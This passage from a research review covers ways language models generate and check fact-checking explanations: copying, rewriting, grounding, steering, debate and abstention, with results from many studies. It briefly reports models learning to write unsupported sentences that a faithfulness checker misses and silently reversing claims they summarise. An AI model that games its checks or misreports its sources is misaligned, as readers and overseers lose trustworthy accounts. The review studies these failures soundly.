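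Even the copied version is incomplete, because none of its sentences mentions 10 million masks. The example also labels the claim "False", although the sentences support the suspension. A program that only selects and tidies sentences cannot point out such a mismatch.

### Copying, rewriting and free generation

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020) was the first study of how to generate such explanations. Atanasova and colleagues used PolitiFact articles, which averaged 904 words, and the journalists' own summaries, which averaged 89. For each article, a program found the four sentences that shared the most wording with the summary. The model then learned to pick such sentences without seeing the summary.

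The researchers scored the results with ROUGE, which measures how much wording a text shares with a human-written one. For single-word overlap, on a scale of 0 to 100, the model scored 35.7 and the first four sentences of each article scored 28.1. The sentences the program had chosen with access to the summary scored only 43.6, so even a much better model could not have come close to the journalists' wording by copying.

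Copied explanations also left out information that readers needed. Pairs of annotators read an explanation and tried to work out whether the claim was true or false. Both were right for 40% of the journalists' summaries, but for only 24% of the copied explanations. Both found too little information to decide for 6.5% of the summaries and 25% of the copied explanations. When the model had also learned to predict the verdict, both annotators were right for 30% of the copied explanations and found too little information for 19%.

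In *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, Kotonya and Toni (2020) combined copying with rewriting, partly because readers without medical knowledge might not understand the original sentences. They trained one version of their model on general fact-checks and another on health claims. Five annotators then judged explanations of 25 claims. In 98.4% of judgements of journalists' explanations, the annotators found no sentence that clashed with the claim and its verdict. The figure was 88.8% for the general model and 76.8% for the health model. Yet the health model had a higher ROUGE score than the general model, 32.3 against 31.4.

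One of the false claims was that, under Obamacare, Medicare would cover hospital care for patients aged 76 and over only if their primary care doctor had admitted them. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for older people. The health model's explanation was neither clear nor faithful. The model wrote that the law "does not require Medicare to admit patients to a hospital", although Medicare pays for care and does not admit patients. It added, "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage."

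Free generation arrived the same year, when Dominik Stammbach and Elliott Ash gave GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, a few examples and had it explain verdicts from retrieved passages. They used it to add explanations to FEVER, a large collection of claims based on Wikipedia. This avoided training a model on thousands of human explanations, but Jolly and colleagues point out that GPT-3 was expensive and access to it was limited. *EX-FEVER* (2023), a later dataset, objects that nobody can guarantee the quality of the generated explanations.

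*Predicting and Explaining Truthfulness* (2021) reports that generated explanations made people better at spotting misinformation but more sceptical about claims. It also reports that verdicts and explanations were more consistent with each other when a system generated them together.

### Smoothing copied sentences

Jolly and colleagues tried to keep the safety of copying and fix the prose afterwards. Their program starts with copied sentences and makes 220 attempts to insert, delete or move a phrase. After each attempt, it calculates a score:

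score = fluency¹·⁵ × similarity × brevity¹·⁴ × names⁰·⁹⁵

Fluency is the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigns to the text. Similarity measures how close the new text is to the copied sentences, brevity rewards shorter text, and the last factor counts names. The program accepts an insertion only if it raises the score by more than 10%, but it accepts deletions that lower the score by up to 3%. A grammar checker then corrects the result, and another model paraphrases it.

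None of the four factors tests whether the new text follows from the old. Two sentences can use similar words and contain the same number of names, yet mean different things.

The edited text scored higher on the Flesch scale, which means it was easier to read. Text that scores from 30 to 50 requires a college education to read, and text that scores from 60 to 70 counts as plain English.

| Explanation | Political claims | Health claims |
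|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences | 58.8 | 48.6 |
| After editing | 60.2 | 53.8 |
| After editing and paraphrasing | 66.3 | 61.4 |
| Written by journalists | 58.8 | 49.3 |

Flesch scores depend on the length of words and sentences, so a text can score well without being coherent. Two annotators also compared the copied and final versions for 40 health claims and 40 political claims. For health claims, both found the final version more fluent more often than the copied one. For political claims, one found the final version more fluent in 57.5% of cases, but the other found the copied sentences more fluent in 77.5%. Both thought the copied sentences covered the political claims better in at least 40% of cases, and the final version in 5% or fewer.

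Readers did not get better at working out the verdict either. Across both types of claim, annotators matched the original verdict in 67 of 120 attempts with copied sentences and 60 of 120 with the final version, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

Two of the published examples contain serious errors. One concerns a false story that the media had covered up an attack by Muslim men on hikers in California. A copied sentence said there was no evidence that the men police had detained had committed a crime. After the program edited and paraphrased it, the sentence said there was no evidence of a crime by "any of the campers or hikers", who were the supposed victims.

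The copied text in this example was also misleading. One sentence stated as fact that police had arrested armed Muslim men after they opened fire on hikers. This was apparently the rumour itself, which the fact-check had quoted to refute it. The copied text didn't show that the sentence was a quotation.

The other example is about whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would have to stop calling Covid-19 an epidemic. According to the copied text, deaths had fallen but remained at the epidemic threshold and were likely to rise. Editing removed the part that refuted the claim, leaving "deaths decreased, but." The paraphrasing model then turned this fragment into a complete sentence in which the latest CDC statement only confirmed the decrease. Jolly and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both final explanations preserved the information needed for the fact-check.

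### When rewriting helps

*Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (Russo, Tekiroğlu and Guerini, 2023) compared 960 combinations of copying, rewriting and training. The best approach selected the sentences most similar to the claim, kept them in their original order, and gave them to a summarising model along with the claim. The table shows ROUGE scores for single words, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, with Pegasus as the summarising model.

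| Method | PolitiFact | Full Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Copied sentences | 39.3 | 30.0 |
| Summary without further training | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Summary after training on fact-checks | 47.6 | 35.5 |

Rewriting brought the text closer to the human explanations only after the model had trained on examples of them, so Russo and colleagues recommend copying when there are no examples to train on.

A claim that Covid-19 vaccinations had caused 1,400 deaths and a million injuries in the UK illustrates what rewriting can add. The copied sentences reported that a free newspaper had made the claim and that the medicines regulator had recorded just over 1,470 deaths following vaccination. That looks like confirmation to a casual reader. The rewritten version explained that a death after a vaccination does not prove that the vaccine caused it, which is the point of the human fact-check. But it also wrongly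 called the claim "technically correct", even though the claim said the vaccinations were the cause.

Training on fact-checks also taught the models the phrases that fact-checkers use. PolitiFact often ends its summaries by rating the claim. The trained models occasionally wrote the fluent but incorrect sentence "we rate this statement as false" about true statements because it was so common in their training data.

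ROUGE is poor at catching such errors. If a model changes "The Commission has decided to suspend deliveries of the masks" to "resume deliveries", nine of the ten words still match, while an accurate paraphrase such as "Officials halted further shipments" matches none. These studies therefore measure similarity to human explanations better than faithfulness to the evidence.

The extractive and abstractive systems above, except the one by Stammbach and Ash, also worked from a finished fact-check. Zeng and Gao (2024), in *JustiLM*, say this oversimplifies the task, because a new claim has no fact-check yet. Their model writes from retrieved documents and uses the finished fact-check only to help with training. Their test claims later became part of the 2026 competition that Truong and Tian entered, which requires systems to write a whole article.

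This change makes pure copying less practical. A fact-checker's article usually contains sentences that connect the evidence to the claim. But a table of death statistics or a regulator's report may never mention the claim, in which case the system has to write the connection itself.

### Is fluency the cause?

Clumsy explanations can also be unfaithful, which suggests that fluency itself isn't the cause. The Medicare explanation was both clumsy and wrong, and the sentence about Covid-19 deaths lost its meaning when the editing program broke it. Paraphrasing then made the sentence fluent, which hid the damage. The journalists' explanations show that new wording need not make an explanation much less accurate, although the journalists had time to check their work.

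More recent models are a better comparison because nearly everything they write is fluent. In the experiment by Zahraei and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far less faithful to documents that contradicted its beliefs than to those that agreed with them. The researchers did not measure fluency, but there is little reason to think its summaries of one group were much more fluent than those of the other, so the model's beliefs are a more likely explanation for the difference.

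Comparing systems by their overall error rates can be misleading unless they reword the evidence to the same degree. Suppose that system A rewords 10 of 100 sentences and gets 3 of them wrong, while system B rewords 80 of 100 and gets 8 wrong. If copied sentences are always right, A has a lower overall error rate than B (3% compared with 8%), but it gets 30% of its reworded sentences wrong, compared with 10% for B. B is therefore the better choice for a developer who needs explanations in new words.

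Jolly and colleagues report that up to 10% of the words in their explanations are new. Neither their study nor the other early ones compare faithfulness at different levels of rewording, so the results cannot separate the effect of how much a system rewrites from the effect of how well it rewrites.

The 2025 and 2026 results discussed earlier show that fluent models still produce unsupported text. None of those experiments compared copied and reworded explanations from the same model, so they leave open whether making a current model less fluent would help. Fluency may also matter because it makes errors harder for readers to notice.

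People's preferences can also conflict with good sourcing. Łajewska and Balog found that people often favour an answer because it is clear or practical. A developer who judged explanations by how useful people found them could therefore choose the less faithful of two systems, even if both were equally fluent.

### Fewer errors, fewer answers

Faithfulness can also conflict with coverage, which is how many questions a system answers or how much of a claim it explains. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao tested this in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) with 62 questions about cancer, asked in Japanese. The website of Japan's National Cancer Center covered the topics of only half the questions.

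The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo-16k, each with passages from the cancer centre's website, with Google search results, and with no source. They instructed the models to admit when they did not know an answer. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, false information or medical statements without evidence. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out unanswered questions.

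| Source | Model | Answered | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre | GPT-4 | 22 of 62 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer centre | GPT-3.5 | 30 of 62 | 2 | 7% |
| Google | GPT-4 | 30 of 62 | 8 | 27% |
| Google | GPT-3.5 | 50 of 62 | 14 | 28% |
| None | GPT-4 | 62 of 62 | 23 | 37% |
| None | GPT-3.5 | 62 of 62 | 25 | 40% |

Nishisako and colleagues give hallucination rates as shares of all 62 questions. With Google, these are 13% for GPT-4 and 23% for GPT-3.5. The two models hallucinated about equally often when they answered, and GPT-4's overall rate was lower because it declined more questions.

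Both models with the cancer centre's passages correctly declined all 31 questions that the website did not cover. But GPT-4 also declined 9 of the 31 questions that the website did cover. The researchers suspect problems in how the system retrieved or stored the passages. GPT-3.5 declined only one of the covered questions, and two of its 30 answers contained hallucinations.

The best system depends on how harmful a false answer is. Suppose an answer without a hallucination earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and an answer with a hallucination loses k points. With the cancer centre's passages, GPT-4 scores 22 points and GPT-3.5 scores 28 − 2k, so GPT-4 is better if k is more than 3. Without a source, GPT-4 scores 39 − 23k, which beats GPT-3.5 with the passages only if k is below 11/21, or about 0.5. For medical advice, k is surely higher than that. The calculation overstates the models' scores,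 because it counts vague answers as full successes.

A refusal can also be more or less helpful. When someone asked where a friend with bile duct cancer should go for treatment in part of Sapporo, GPT-4, given no source, listed a hospital that does not exist. GPT-3.5, given the cancer centre's passages, wrote that it had no information about hospitals there but suggested contacting a cancer support centre.

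The study measured factuality, not faithfulness to the evidence. For example, both models that used Google results recommended the turkey tail mushroom as effective against cancer. Nishisako and colleagues did not check the websites Google found, so the models may have faithfully repeated a bad source. Also, only one researcher classified the answers, consulting a colleague about unclear cases.

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are old models, but the same trade-off appears in newer ones. For example, when Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro abstain whenever its two answers disagreed, it made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers.

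Cautious fact-checking explanations often leave out the reason for the verdict. A system that deletes every sentence it cannot support may be left with "The claim is false" and a link. That text is fully supported if the verdict is right, but it does not tell the reader why the claim is false.

### Does preference training reward full answers?

If people prefer confident, detailed answers to short or hedged ones, preference training could teach a model to fill gaps instead of admitting them.

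Some evidence suggests that people have such preferences. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them spot wrong answers. Automatic judges can have similar tendencies. Under WildBench's grading guide, a fair answer with some hallucinations can score higher than "I don't know".

It is harder to show that preference training passes these tastes on to models. In Zahraei and colleagues' experiment, Tulu-3 reversed far more harmful or biased claims without saying so after preference training than before. This suggests that the training rewarded avoiding harmful statements, not writing detailed or confident prose. Naboulsi found that most of the increase in invented citations came before preference training, when the models learned from example answers. Those examples may have been detailed and confident, so a model could learn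 the style without being rewarded for it.

Rewarding short answers would not necessarily solve the problem. The scoring formula that Jolly and colleagues used gives extra points for brevity, and their program cut the phrase that refuted the claim about Covid-19 deaths. A short explanation can be as misleading as a padded one if the reward does not depend on what the evidence supports.

Researchers could directly test whether people's preference for full, confident prose leads models to add unsupported details by training two copies of one model on the same questions. For the first copy, people would choose between answers as usual. For the second, they would see the evidence and choose between answers of equal length and confidence. If the first copy then added more unsupported details when explaining new claims, the preference would be a likely cause.

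## What reduces unsupported text, and what does it cost?

Developers can try to prevent unsupported text before a model writes, limit it during writing, remove it afterwards, or have the model write less. Most studies of these methods count correct verdicts and few count unsupported statements, but a method can improve verdicts without making explanations more faithful.

### Finding better evidence

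Grounding means giving a model evidence and telling it to use only that evidence when it writes. The evidence usually comes from a search. A typical system looks for passages that share words with the claim and passages with a similar meaning, merges the two lists, has another model rank the results, and keeps the top few.

Good evidence makes verdicts much more accurate. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 1,268 social media posts that Snopes had checked. Its verdicts were right 30.6% of the time when it saw only the text of the post, and 84.5% of the time when it also had the evidence from the Snopes article. Their system, AgentFact, used the same model but had to search the web for evidence, and was right 57.8% of the time.

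Evidence helped less with claims that Snopes had rated unproven. GPT-4o-mini recognised 49.3% of these without evidence and only 31.0% with it. Part of the drop occurred because the model overused the "unproven" label when it had no evidence. The published scores imply that about 8% of its "unproven" verdicts were right without evidence and 24% with it. An explanation that defends "true" or "false" for an unproven claim has to say more than the evidence supports.

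The size of the collection being searched also affects accuracy. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model checked 293 claims, first against small collections of evidence selected by human annotators, then against full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections, depending on the set of claims. Searches in which the model generated follow-up questions did not recover the loss. In the small collections, these searches took two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, also without a consistent gain in accuracy.

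Finding the evidence did not ensure correct verdicts either. In the small collections, a single search found all the annotated evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, yet the system still got between 19% and 35% of verdicts wrong. More searching can even make citations less accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found this when it tested 14 models that write long research reports, although the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

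Some current models stay very close to the evidence when the task is easy. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim, its verdict, the evidence and an existing explanation, and asked them to rewrite the explanation for different kinds of reader. A rewrite passed if it kept the meaning of the verdict, stated only what the evidence supported and did not overstate it. GPT-6 Astra passed 99.1% of the time, Gemini 3.8 Flash 93.4%, Claude Sonnet 5 83.2% and the small Qwen3.5-4B 74.0%.

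These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Three language models judged the rewrites by majority vote, and no human checked their judgements on fidelity. The researchers had also dropped every claim for which another model could not produce four acceptable explanations, which probably removed the hardest claims.

Grounding does not protect against false sources. In the experiments on conflicting evidence, some models readily changed correct verdicts when given false evidence. AgentFact sorts sources into reliable, unreliable, satirical and uncertain before it reasons from them. This may keep out a satirical website, but the system still cited a page of stock photographs as evidence about an execution in China.

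### Citing sources and splitting the claim

A developer can number the passages and require the model to put a passage number after each sentence, so readers know which one to open. The cited passage may still not support the sentence. Some legal research tools, for example, have cited real cases for things the courts had not said.

A model can also write a sentence first and attach a plausible passage afterwards. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) tested whether training search agents to give correct answers makes this less common, by comparing three trained agents with the models they came from. None of the changes it reports was distinguishable from zero. On one set of questions, for example, the rate for an agent called Search-R1 changed by −1.2 points (margin of error −6.9 to 4.2). The paper's explanation for these results is that the training never penalised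 an agent for citing the wrong passage.

Splitting a claim into questions acts earlier, since each question gets its own search. Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes ten yes-or-no questions, five on the assumption that the claim is true and five on the assumption that it is false.
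2. The system searches the web for each question and summarises the top ten pages.
3. GPT-4o-mini merges the summaries for each question and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified".
4. A small program turns the counts of these answers into one of six verdicts.
5. GPT-4o-mini writes an article from the questions, the merged summaries and the verdict.

One claim was that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying federal unemployment benefits related to Covid-19. The first group of questions included whether Wisconsin was the last, and the second included whether records showed another state starting later. The second question makes the system look for evidence against the claim, which a search for the claim's own wording might miss.

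Verdicts from Altoe and colleagues' system were 12% more accurate than those of the best earlier method, counting a verdict as correct if it was within one step of the right answer on the six-step scale. To check for hallucination, they surveyed 103 journalists, who rated qualities such as relevance, coverage and logic, and compared the summaries with human-written ones. The journalists did not check each statement against the web pages, so their ratings don't measure how much of the text was unsupported. The method also takes a lot of summarising, with up to 100 pages for each claim, and each round could drop a qualification or add a detail.

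### Rewarding faithfulness

If training rewards only correct answers, a model gains nothing by supporting them properly. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a system for medical questions, gives an accuracy reward for a correct answer only if an entailment model finds that the retrieved evidence supports the statements in the explanation. Under this rule, a verdict of "False" on the Foxworthy claim would receive no accuracy reward if the explanation called Edmunds a retired teacher and the entailment model flagged that statement as unsupported.

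*EvidenceRL* (2026) similarly rewards a model for each statement that is consistent with the supplied evidence. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) uses a language model as the judge and averages several yes-or-no checks of the citations and the logic. It acknowledges that the training does not improve the search, and that an explanation that passes may still not describe the computation behind the answer. With any such reward, a model can also learn to write the kinds of unsupported sentences that the checker misses.

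Training on checked examples can make a small model much more faithful. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on rewrites that had passed an automatic check and that simulated readers preferred. The pass rate of the model's own rewrites rose from 74.0% to 95.8%. One of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, had also checked the training examples, so the trained model may have learned that judge's standards and mistakes.

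Their experiment also gives some evidence that preference training makes models less faithful. After the first stage of training, 95.4% of the rewrites passed a check by GPT-5.6 Luna alone. In the second stage, the model learned from simulated readers' choices among its own rewrites. The share of rewrites that these readers preferred to the original explanation rose from 82.7% to 89.8%, but the pass rate fell to 93.3%. Filtering the training examples did not fully prevent this drop, since the researchers had already removed every sampled rewrite that failed the check. In versions that selected examples less carefully, the pass rate fell to between 86% and 88%.

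### REFLEX

Kong and colleagues took a different approach with REFLEX, which changes a model's internal activity while it writes. As described earlier, they had fine-tuned Llama 2 on human fact-checks without giving it evidence, and this had corrected some verdicts and spoiled others. REFLEX uses those disagreements between the original model and the fine-tuned one:

1. Both models give verdicts on the training claims. The researchers keep the claims that only one of them gets right.
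2. At each layer of the network, a simple classifier learns to separate the internal activity behind the right verdicts from the activity behind the wrong ones. This gives a direction, v.
3. While the fine-tuned model writes, the program shifts its activity along that direction.
4. The program deletes stretches of the explanation in which the activity mostly points the opposite way.

If h is the list of numbers that represents a token at one layer, the shift is

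h′ = h + αv

where α sets its strength and may be negative. The researchers choose the layer, the direction and α by how much the shift raises the probability of the correct verdict.

They derive one direction from the claims that only the fine-tuned model got right, and strengthen it because they assume that training improved the model's style of reasoning. They derive another from the claims that only the original model got right, and use it to try to suppress the damage they assume training did to the model's knowledge. These assumptions are interpretations, since a fine-tuned model could also correct a verdict because training helped it recall a fact.

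On RAW-FC, a set of claims from Snopes, the fine-tuned Llama 2 scored 60.6 out of 100 for its verdicts, and REFLEX raised this to 65.0. L-Defense, the best earlier system in the REFLEX paper's main comparison, scored 61.2. REFLEX used 465 of these disagreements, while L-Defense used 32,240 explanations written by GPT-3.5. The test set had only 200 claims, so the 4.4-point gain amounts to roughly nine verdicts.

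Ten students rated explanations of 30 claims on a scale of 1 to 5. Average misleadingness fell from 2.35 without steering to 1.75 with it, and readability rose from 2.62 to 3.96. The steered explanations were also about a third as long, which may account for much of the gain in readability.

The method helped a newer model, Qwen3, much less, raising its score by 1.0 point on RAW-FC, 0.4 on a second dataset and 0.2 on a third. A direction learned from one set of claims also did not reliably work on another. Transferring directions this way raised Llama 2's score by 7.5 points in one case and lowered Qwen3's by 17.3 in another. The best Qwen3 result on RAW-FC in the main comparison, 63.2, came from a version that had evidence and gave only a verdict, although Kong and colleagues suggest that evidence introduces noise.

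REFLEX also aims for explanations that fit their verdicts and do not contradict themselves. Kong and colleagues call such explanations "faithful", though this does not require faithfulness to the evidence. Their raters judged how misleading an explanation was by whether it agreed with the true verdict. REFLEX's explanations may be more coherent, but on two of the three datasets, the main version's explanations still had no evidence behind them.

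### Checking after writing

The simplest repair is to ask the model to find and correct its own mistakes. In the test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-3.5's explanations contained 32 errors when it revised its own work, compared with 25 when it used a direct prompt. A model that invents a detail because it is plausible may keep it for the same reason when revising. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), which studied models that work with images and text, found that models mentioned objects that weren't in the image more often when giving feedback on a whole answer than when giving feedback on one fact at a time.

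Correction works better when the check returns new information. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) collected 33 unsupported claims that a Qwen model made in 512 trials. The model corrected all 33 when a check returned evidence against them, but changed none when the check returned no information. This is a serious weakness for fact-checking because most invented details have no evidence against them. If a search finds nothing about Edmunds's profession, the model should delete "a retired teacher".

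Systems that check each statement separately can apply that rule. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a program looks for a passage that clearly supports each statement. If S of n statements have support, precision is S/n. Recall compares S with K, the number of supported statements that a full answer should contain:

recall = min(S/K, 1)

Suppose an explanation has eight statements, six of them supported, and K is 8. Precision and recall are both 75%. Deleting the two unsupported statements raises precision to 100% but leaves recall at 75%, because the explanation still has only six supported statements.

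Real checkers also delete supported sentences. In the earlier example of a detector that judges 86% of sentences correctly, deleting everything it flags lowers the share of unsupported sentences from 3% to 0.5%, but also removes 14% of the supported ones. Revising the flagged sentences instead could preserve some of that content, but each revision is new text that needs another check.

Rules written as ordinary code can also lower accuracy. In the experiment with small and full collections, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced a verdict with "not enough information" if the model had not marked any passage as supporting it. One claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed. The model had the right passage and correctly concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. The rule then changed the verdict to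 "not enough information" instead of "refuted". On one set of 100 real-world claims, such rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65%, just below the 66% that a program would score by always answering "refuted".

### Debate between models

Kim and colleagues tried to get better feedback by having several copies of GPT-3.5 discuss an explanation before one of them revised it. In their method, Multi-Agent Debate Refinement, two copies act as debaters, one as a judge and one as a refiner.

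1. GPT-3.5 writes an explanation from the claim and the evidence.
2. One debater looks for errors using the list of nine error types. The other looks for anything unfaithful without the list. Each suggests corrections.
3. The judge decides whether the two sets of feedback agree.
4. If they do not, each debater reads the other's feedback, adds errors it had missed and withdraws mistaken objections. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge finds agreement or the debate reaches a fixed limit.
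5. The refiner receives both sets of feedback and rewrites the explanation.

Human annotators then checked 20 explanations for each method.

| Method | Explanations without errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 4 of 20 (20%) | 25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 1 of 20 (5%) | 42 |
| Self-correction | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 |
| Debate | 6 of 20 (30%) | 17 |

Debate raised the share of faithful explanations only from 20% to 30%, a difference of two explanations, which could easily be chance. The fall from 25 errors to 17 is more encouraging, but 14 of the 20 explanations still contained at least one error. The judge checks only whether the debaters agree, and all four roles use the same model. If GPT-3.5 treats "there is no evidence" as no stronger than "we could not find evidence", the debaters can agree to keep the stronger claim even though it is wrong.

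Later work suggests that debate can make explanations worse while verdicts stay fairly accurate. Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, scored responses by splitting them into statements and checking each against the evidence. One debate system kept 88% of the accuracy of a model working alone, but its score for supported statements fell by 43%. When a debate ended in a majority vote, the score fell to 1.7% of the original level.

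Shin's explanation uses a result from information theory. Let E be the evidence, Oₜ the text after round t, and I the amount of information that the text carries about the evidence. If each round works only from the text of the previous one, then on average

I(E; Oₜ₊₁) ≤ I(E; Oₜ)

A text written only from an earlier one cannot regain what the earlier one lost unless the models consult the evidence again. A procedure that brought the evidence back in each round recovered 98% of the original score. These scores come from software, and Shin found that human raters of faithfulness agreed with one another hardly more often than they would by chance, so their ratings could not show whether the software was right.

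*Tool-MAD* (2026) lets the debaters search for new evidence as they argue. It reports improvements of up to 35.5% over an early debate system and 5.5% over one that searched only before the debate. Those tests measured how well the system verified claims, not how much unsupported text it wrote.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) describes a stricter successor. Two models propose findings about a claim, each with a quotation from the evidence, and ordinary code checks that the quotation occurs in the passage. An auditor model then judges what the quotation shows, without being told which side proposed it or what it was supposed to prove. Code derives the verdict from the findings that survive, or abstains if there are none.

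They tested this "Tribunal" on 300 claims with fixed evidence, using the same 9-billion-parameter Qwen model in every role. The table compares it with a single reading and with a vote among five readings by the same model.

| Method | Correct verdicts, of 300 | Verdicts other than "not enough information" | Correct among those | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 186 | 203 | 75% | 3,754 |
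| Vote of five | 196 | 212 | 77% | 18,678 |
| Tribunal | 164 | 166 | 78% | 17,244 |

The Tribunal cost more than four times as much as a single reading and got fewer verdicts right, mainly because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single reading had judged correctly. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one and the single reading's elsewhere gave 195 correct verdicts, about the same as the vote. Every quotation was real, which an ordinary citation does not guarantee, but the study scored only the verdicts, so it does not show whether the surviving findings justified them.

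### Abstaining or showing only the evidence

A system can avoid writing an unsupported explanation by declining to give a verdict. *MiniVer-V* (2026), which checks short videos, adds evidence until it reaches a sufficiency threshold, and answers "insufficient" if the evidence runs out first. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) splits a scientific claim into conditions, checks each with a separate entailment model, and abstains if the risk of error is too high.

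Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* found that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the balance between accuracy and hallucination. *KARL* (2026) reports improving both on factual questions. Its training reduced the hallucination rate by 38.6% and raised accuracy by 4.0% for a Llama 3.1 model, and the corresponding changes for a Qwen2.5 model were 20.3% and 3.3%. The paper also describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when a model can learn to decline too often.

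Other training can undo these gains. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites a benchmark of 20 leading models in which training for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. The paper's own remedy, tested on tax questions, is a separate check that runs alongside the main model and overrides its answer if the question contains a contradiction. This recovered 70% to 83% of the abstentions and lowered accuracy on sound questions by at most 5.1 points.

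Models abstain both too rarely and too often. When Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, their systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims, perhaps from memory. With the evidence present, a larger Qwen model answered "not enough information" on 151 of the 300 claims, although that was the correct verdict for only 45. Abstaining also doesn't prevent invented details in the explanation when the system is right to give a verdict.

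The remaining option is to show the passages with little or no generated text, so the model can invent little or nothing. The reader experiments suggest that passages mislead people less than a wrong explanation does. But passages take more than twice as long to read, and a badly chosen one can also mislead, like the copied sentence that repeated a rumour about hikers in California.

### What each method guarantees

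| Method | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Better search | Nothing about the text | The model misreads good evidence or follows a false source |
| Sentence-level citation | A place to look for each cited sentence | The passage does not support the sentence |
| Quotation checked by code | The quoted words are in the source | The quotation is out of context |
| Splitting into questions | A separate search for each question | Summaries lose or add details |
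| Rewards for faithfulness | Nothing about a particular explanation | The model learns the checker's mistakes |
| REFLEX | Nothing about the evidence | The explanation fits the verdict but has no source |
| Self-correction | Nothing | The model repeats or adds errors |
| Deleting statements that fail a check | Every remaining statement passed the check | The checker misses errors and deletes sound text |
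| Debate | The models agreed or reached the limit | They agree on a mistake |
| Abstention | No verdict to defend when the system abstains | The system abstains too often or too rarely |
| Passages only | The exact words of the source | The source is false or the selection misleading |

Combining methods helps most when they fail on different sentences. If two checkers each miss 14% of unsupported sentences and their misses are unrelated, only about 2% get past both (0.14 × 0.14). If they miss the same sentences, 14% still get through, and the second checker adds work without catching anything more.

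Language models share more errors than chance would predict. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a study of 71 models in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. In their own experiment, replacing the Tribunal's Qwen auditor with a different company's model, Google's Gemma 4, did not make the verdicts more reliable, and the auditor's errors still coincided with those of a single Qwen reading about as much as before. Before counting a second checker as a safeguard, a developer therefore has to measure how often it misses the same errors as the first. One way is to have people label a sample of real explanations.
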